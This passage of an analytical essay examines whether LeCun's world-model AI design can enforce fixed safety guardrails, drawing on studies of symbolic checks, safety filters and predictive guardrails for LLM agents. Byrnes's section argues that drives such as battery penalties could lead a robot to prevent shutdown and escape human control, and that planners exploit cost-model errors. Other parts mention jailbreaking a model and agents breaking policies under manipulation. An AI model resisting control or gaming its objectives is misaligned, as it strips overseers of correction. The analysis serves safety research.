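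LeCun's emphasis changed with his opponent. When arguing with Bengio about how to build AI, he called LLMs intrinsically unsafe. In Seoul, arguing against calls to slow AI development down, he offered fine-tuning as a reassurance. Fine-tuning reassures only to the extent that it works, and the better it works, the less urgent it is to replace LLMs for safety's sake. LeCun could answer that imperfect fine-tuning is good enough for now, since he also said that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. But this answer addresses the fear of a takeover, not misuse by people. Someone who jailbreaks a model to attack a bank needs only a model that is good at software, and LeCun accepts that present models are.

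LeCun's claim about objective-driven AI was also milder than before. In February he said such a system "must" respect its guardrails by construction. In October he said he expected future systems to check safety constraints before acting. He admitted that this would not be simple to achieve, but still thought engineers could do it.

### AMI Labs

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, as a Paris company that builds world models for industry. AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, a term he was already using at Meta in a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company is developing its world models with JEPA. These accounts describe prediction and planning, but none mentions a guardrail that AMI Labs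 has built or tested. JRJ adds that the underlying technology is still unproven in complex real environments.

LeCun told Manyika that JEPA works by discarding details it cannot predict, and that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. A guardrail against hurting people therefore depends on some of the hardest predictions the system has to make.

LeCun also hopes that future systems can estimate how reliable their own predictions are. That would help with Marcus's worry about unfamiliar situations, because a system could detect when its predictions were unreliable. But LeCun was discussing curiosity, and his advice for a machine unsure of an action's outcome was to take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compared this to infants throwing toys from a highchair to see them fall. A robot holding a knife should instead refrain from acting when it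 is unsure of the outcome.

In the earlier kitchen example, this choice affects how often the robot slows down. If the robot plans for the average outcome and puts the chance of a person being there at p, the fast swing has an expected cost of 1 for the task plus 10p for the guardrail. When p is below 0.3, this is less than the cost of moving slowly, which is 4, so the robot will swing the knife at full speed even with a 29 per cent chance that someone is in reach. If it plans for the worst outcome, it will slow down whenever a person might be there, which is nearly always the case in a busy kitchen.

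## Whether fixed rules can bind a learned system

The fourth premise of Marcus's argument is that LeCun's design also depends on learning, and that nobody has shown it keeps to its constraints. The fact that LLMs break instructions doesn't prove that LeCun's planner would break its constraints, because the planner would have a scoring step that LLMs lack. It could still do harm unless the designers wrote the rule correctly, the system perceived its situation and predicted the results of its actions correctly, and the search for an action could not get around the rule.

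The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats an accurate world model and a cost that covers every hazard as separate conditions, so that a failure of one isn't blamed on the other. A plan can stay within the cost limit in the system's predictions and still exceed it in the world.

### Where hardwiring works

Chess is an easy case for binding a learned model with fixed rules. *AutoHarness* (2026), by Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that illegal moves accounted for 78 per cent of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a recent chess competition between models. The researchers put an ordinary program between the model and the game. The program checks each move the model proposes against the rules and the current board, rejects it if it is illegal, and prompts the model for another. This is a symbolic check, a rule in ordinary code that permits or blocks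 an action regardless of how the learned model ranks it. It keeps illegal moves off the board even if the model itself has not improved at chess.

Gemini wrote the checking code itself and revised it whenever the game reported a mistake, which took 64 rounds for chess. The finished programs produced only legal moves in long test runs of 145 games. Lou and colleagues left out nine games, such as Mafia, where moves are free text or conversation. The method needs an exact rule, an exact record of the board and, while the model is writing the code, a referee that is always right.

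Business software has many rules of this kind. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the written policies of three AI assistants, one for airline customers, one for drivers and one for medical records. LLMs generated the medical policy because the original test had none. The researchers judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements on the assistants' behaviour, or 74 per cent. All but five of those 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

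Some of the remaining requirements concerned style, such as staying neutral. Others prohibited making things up or set the order of a conversation. The rest required common sense. For example, the airline's assistant may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Engineers could instead write code that allows compensation only when the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this cruder rule would turn away customers who asked in any other way.

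The researchers also ran the assistants with the policies only in their prompts. The assistants then broke enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the test, and did worst when a simulated user tried to manipulate them. With the checks in place the figure was necessarily zero, because the checks reject every call that breaks a rule they cover. That figure excludes the requirements that code could not express. The more informative result is that the assistants completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The driver's assistant completed 72 per cent of tasks with the checks and 59 per cent without, perhaps because it could read what was wrong in the error messages and try again.

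Engineers can therefore hardwire some constraints on a system that learns, and Marcus, who favours classical programs, has little reason to deny it. His objection has to be about how much such rules can cover. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 safety benchmarks, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents gave the agent a general policy exact enough to verify. LeCun wants guardrails for machines that move among people. An airline's program can look up a ticket in a database, but a machine with a rule against running someone over has to work out where the person is.

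### When the robot misjudges the room

When the kitchen robot plans for the average outcome, it swings the knife fast if p, its estimate of the chance that a person is near, is below 0.3. Suppose a cook in white is standing against a white wall and the robot puts p at 0.02. It calculates the cost of a fast swing as 1 + 10p = 1.2, so it swings fast beside the cook. Because the cook is there, the actual cost is 11. The designers wrote the guardrail correctly and the search found the plan with the lowest estimated cost, but the robot's estimate of p was wrong.

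Replacing the penalty with a strict limit doesn't solve this. Suppose the designers forbid any plan whose expected harm, 10p, is above 0.5. The robot computes an expected harm of 0.2, so the plan passes, although the actual harm score is 10. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would stop this swing, but the plan would still pass if the robot put p at 0.005. However low the designers set the limit, a plan can pass if the robot mistakenly makes p small enough, unless they forbid fast swings altogether.

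Another weakness of a limit on expected harm is that it does not guarantee that any single swing is safe, even when p is accurate. At p = 0.05 the plan just meets the limit of 0.5, but in a hundred such swings a person will be nearby about five times. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, likewise notes that training methods that cap expected cost do not guarantee that any single run is safe.

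In a real test, a safety system failed because it misperceived the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot with a safety filter, a component that watches the proposed actions and takes over when it predicts a failure. The filter was supposed to lift a pan before it overheated. With only an ordinary colour camera, it failed to prevent burns 85 per cent of the time, because heat barely shows in an ordinary picture. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

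Better sensors help only if the system keeps what they detect. A world model's encoder compresses each image into an internal representation, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter working on this representation can distinguish only what the encoder has kept. This is a particular concern for LeCun because JEPA discards details it cannot predict. If one of those details is the first sign that a child is about to run, later guardrails cannot recover it.

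A world model's errors are dangerous when it predicts harmless results for unsafe actions, because the filter then overestimates how safe the actions are and intervenes too late. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with what the sensors then report and planning for worse outcomes as the errors grow. This should help when the model's predictions worsen gradually, but it helps less when the first mistake is already serious.

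### What the search finds

In LeCun's reactive mode, the system acts without computing the cost, so it can bypass the rule. Designers could prevent this by sending every action through the guardrail, though that would slow the system. The planner's search for actions is harder to fix. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner like LeCun's picks actions only because they score well, whether or not they resemble anything in the training data. It therefore drives the world model into situations that appeared rarely or never in training, where its errors are large and build up over the length of the plan. The paper's first remedy is to run the planner, correct the predicted results and train the world model on them. For a robot with a knife, somebody would have to collect those corrections in a simulator or by letting the robot make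 mistakes.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, thinks the cost module has the same problem. In his post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he asks what code would make a machine empathetic. LeCun's paper contains none, so Byrnes guesses how it might be written. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human feels joy or pain. A neural network learns to predict the ratings. The designers then freeze the network and install it in the fixed part of the cost module.

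The result is immutable, as LeCun requires, but it is still a learned system, with all the weaknesses Marcus complains of. It might give excellent scores to a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips and thanking the machine for the drugs. Byrnes thought some failure of this kind was likely.

Byrnes identifies two places where learning can go wrong. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic, which learns to estimate future cost, has to evaluate plans unlike any the machine has tried. Because the machine searches for low costs, it tends to find cases that either one wrongly scores as low. Byrnes imagines a machine that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds that certain odd textures score better than any real human joy. The critic's problem would grow with the machine's abilities, because a machine that can invent things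 has many more unfamiliar plans to choose from.

Commenters on the post noted that in LeCun's design the cost module receives the world model's internal representation rather than raw video, so people would have to label states that they cannot easily read. The representation also changes as the world model learns, while the cost module stays the same, so a rule that was correct at first could later mean something else. Designers could freeze the world model too, but the machine would then stop learning about the world.

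Byrnes also objects to some of the drives that LeCun does describe. A robot penalized for a low battery has a reason to prevent people from stopping it recharging, and penalties for pain and boredom give it similar reasons to escape human control. Byrnes doesn't think removing these drives would be enough because he, like Bengio, expects many other goals to have the same side effect.

His objection is strong against empathy and submission but weaker against low-level guardrails such as a speed limit near people, which only requires the system to learn to detect people. Byrnes also doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble. Human brains contain some mechanism for kindness, which he considers a decent but not strong reason to expect that engineers could build one.

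Ivan Vendrov read the same paper more hopefully. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* he argues that LeCun's machine would be much easier to inspect than other kinds of AI, because it makes an explicit plan and its world model only predicts. People could check the predicted states for a catastrophe before the machine acted. They would first have to decode the world model's internal states, which Vendrov considered feasible. The parts would also have to stay separate, because a world model trained together with the other parts might begin to steer the machine's behaviour as well as predict its results.

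Vendrov expected most of the machine's dangerous or safe behaviour to emerge from the way its parts interacted, so he did not think the fixed costs would determine whether it was safe. He expected developers to depend on simulation and adversarial testing, much as makers of self-driving cars do. His rule of thumb was that each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, costs ten times as much as the last.

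### Tests of predictive guardrails

Several groups have since built systems that predict an action's consequences and block the action if those consequences look bad. Most of these systems guard LLM agents, and none tests LeCun's full architecture, which includes a hierarchy of plans, a critic and social guardrails.

The closest example is a parking system from researchers at Toyota and two American universities. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) froze a JEPA world model and trained two further networks to translate its output into physical terms. One predicts where the vehicle will go, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The constraints themselves are geometric. The vehicle must not hit anything, leave the workspace or, if it has a trailer, jackknife.

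The researchers measured the errors in the system's earlier path predictions on separate test drives and used them to draw a margin around each new predicted path, wide enough to contain the true path with a chosen probability. A plan passes only if every position inside the margin meets the constraints and the vehicle could still stop safely. The system checks the final plan as well as the candidates because it averages good candidates together, and the average of two safe routes can hit an obstacle between them.

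When parking a tractor with a trailer, the planner without this shield broke a constraint in 34.4 per cent of trials. With the shield it broke none, and it parked successfully in 82.3 per cent of trials, up from 60.4. The shielded planner had no violations in 288 trials across three parking tasks, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. This supports LeCun, because a fixed constraint held on top of a learned world model. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the ones the researchers used to set the margin and that the obstacles stay still, and neither assumption reliably holds for the cook in the kitchen.

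Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft and other machines within safe limits. They trained a small language model to estimate how close an agent would come to failure even if it did its best to avoid failure from then on. When the estimate is too close, the guardrail substitutes a safer action. Refusing to act does not protect a car that is already heading for an obstacle, and the same problem affects any robot designed to stop when no plan passes its safety checks.

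In simulated driving, the trained guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5 on its lowest thinking setting, with no special training, failed in 59.4 per cent. A version with perfect information about the simulated world still failed in 13.2 per cent, so failure was probably unavoidable from some starting positions. The trained guardrail overestimated its ability to recover, and recognised only 56 per cent of the actions that led to failure. In a shopping test it kept the basket under a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points, no better than GPT-4o. When it advised a simulated driver that could ignore it, failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent, or from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent if the driver followed only urgent warnings. The method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and a safety rule that does not change after training.

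*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM as the world model for an agent that operates a computer. Before each action, the LLM describes in words what will happen next and how the action may affect the task later, and lists any policies the action would violate. If the risk is too high, the agent has to reconsider. Compliance with the policies rose from 87.0 to 99.0 per cent of tasks on one benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another, and the agent also finished more of its tasks. Prediction accounts for only part of the gain, because general safety advice in the prompt alone raised compliance to 95.0 per cent on the first benchmark, and showing the agent the policies alone raised it to 89.3 per cent on the second.

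SafePred did much worse when a rival group tested it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafePred flagged 37.0 per cent of unsafe runs on one benchmark and 14.7 per cent on another. The two groups measured different things, since an agent can comply with a policy without a guardrail intervening, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a figure from one test will hold on another. DreamGuard's own results also varied between benchmarks. It is a small, fast network that keeps a running estimate of risk, and it caught 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs on the benchmark that supplied its training data. On three others it caught between 74 and 77 per cent, with false alarms on up to 29 per cent of safe runs. When it guarded a live agent, the safety rate was 72.9 per cent.

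In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether prediction caused such gains. They ran four LLM agents without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with a guardrail that used the predictions to block actions. In digital office work, blocking improved all four agents' safety scores, by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. In household tasks, it raised the share of runs that were both successful and demonstrably safe from 20 to 33 per cent for one agent, but lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as much text processing in the office tasks and three times as much in the household ones.

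The researchers then tampered with the predictions. For one agent, replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but the agent's completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is poor evidence that a guardrail's predictions are accurate.

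Some of this would not apply to LeCun's planner. An LLM agent can misread a warning or treat a low risk score as permission to stop checking, whereas his planner uses the score directly to choose a plan. The study's forecasting results are more troubling for him. The researchers tested seven LLMs as predictors, and several missed many more of the risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. LeCun's guardrail cost adds up harm along the whole predicted path, so it depends on those later forecasts being right. A JEPA model trained on video might forecast better than an LLM does, but the parking tests are too easy to show this because their obstacles don't move.
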